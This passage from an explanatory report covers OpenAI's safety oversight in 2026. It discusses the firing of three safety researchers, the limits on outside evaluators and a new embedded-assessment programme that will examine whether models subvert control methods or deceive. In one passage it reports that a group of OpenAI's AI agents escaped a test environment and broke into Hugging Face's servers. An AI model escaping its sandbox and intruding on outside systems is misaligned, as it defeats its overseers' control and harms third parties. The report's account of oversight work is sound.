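In September 2024 OpenAI set up a mission alignment team to promote its aim of making AGI benefit humanity. It later disbanded that team as well and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By October 2026 its oversight bodies included the Safety and Security Committee, a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cited TechCrunch.

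Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, sent those three bodies an open letter that month. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

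Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The company replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Emily Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, while Wang said the reason was accessing an executive's email. Like Leike, the three have first-hand knowledge and a personal stake, but in their case the company directly disputes the account.

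### Outside checks in 2026

OpenAI already used outside evaluators before the Hugging Face incident, but on terms that limited their independence. METR (2026) tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to its raw reasoning, but under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results. In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

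The programme that followed is narrower. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organizations whose staff would work inside it: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their assignments in detail:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will look at training, testing and use within the company, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out.
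- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with any employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access does not meet Altman's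 commitment, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. METR kept its role, though its access is much more limited than an employee's. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge had no such provision, and the public learned of the shortage only after Leike resigned.
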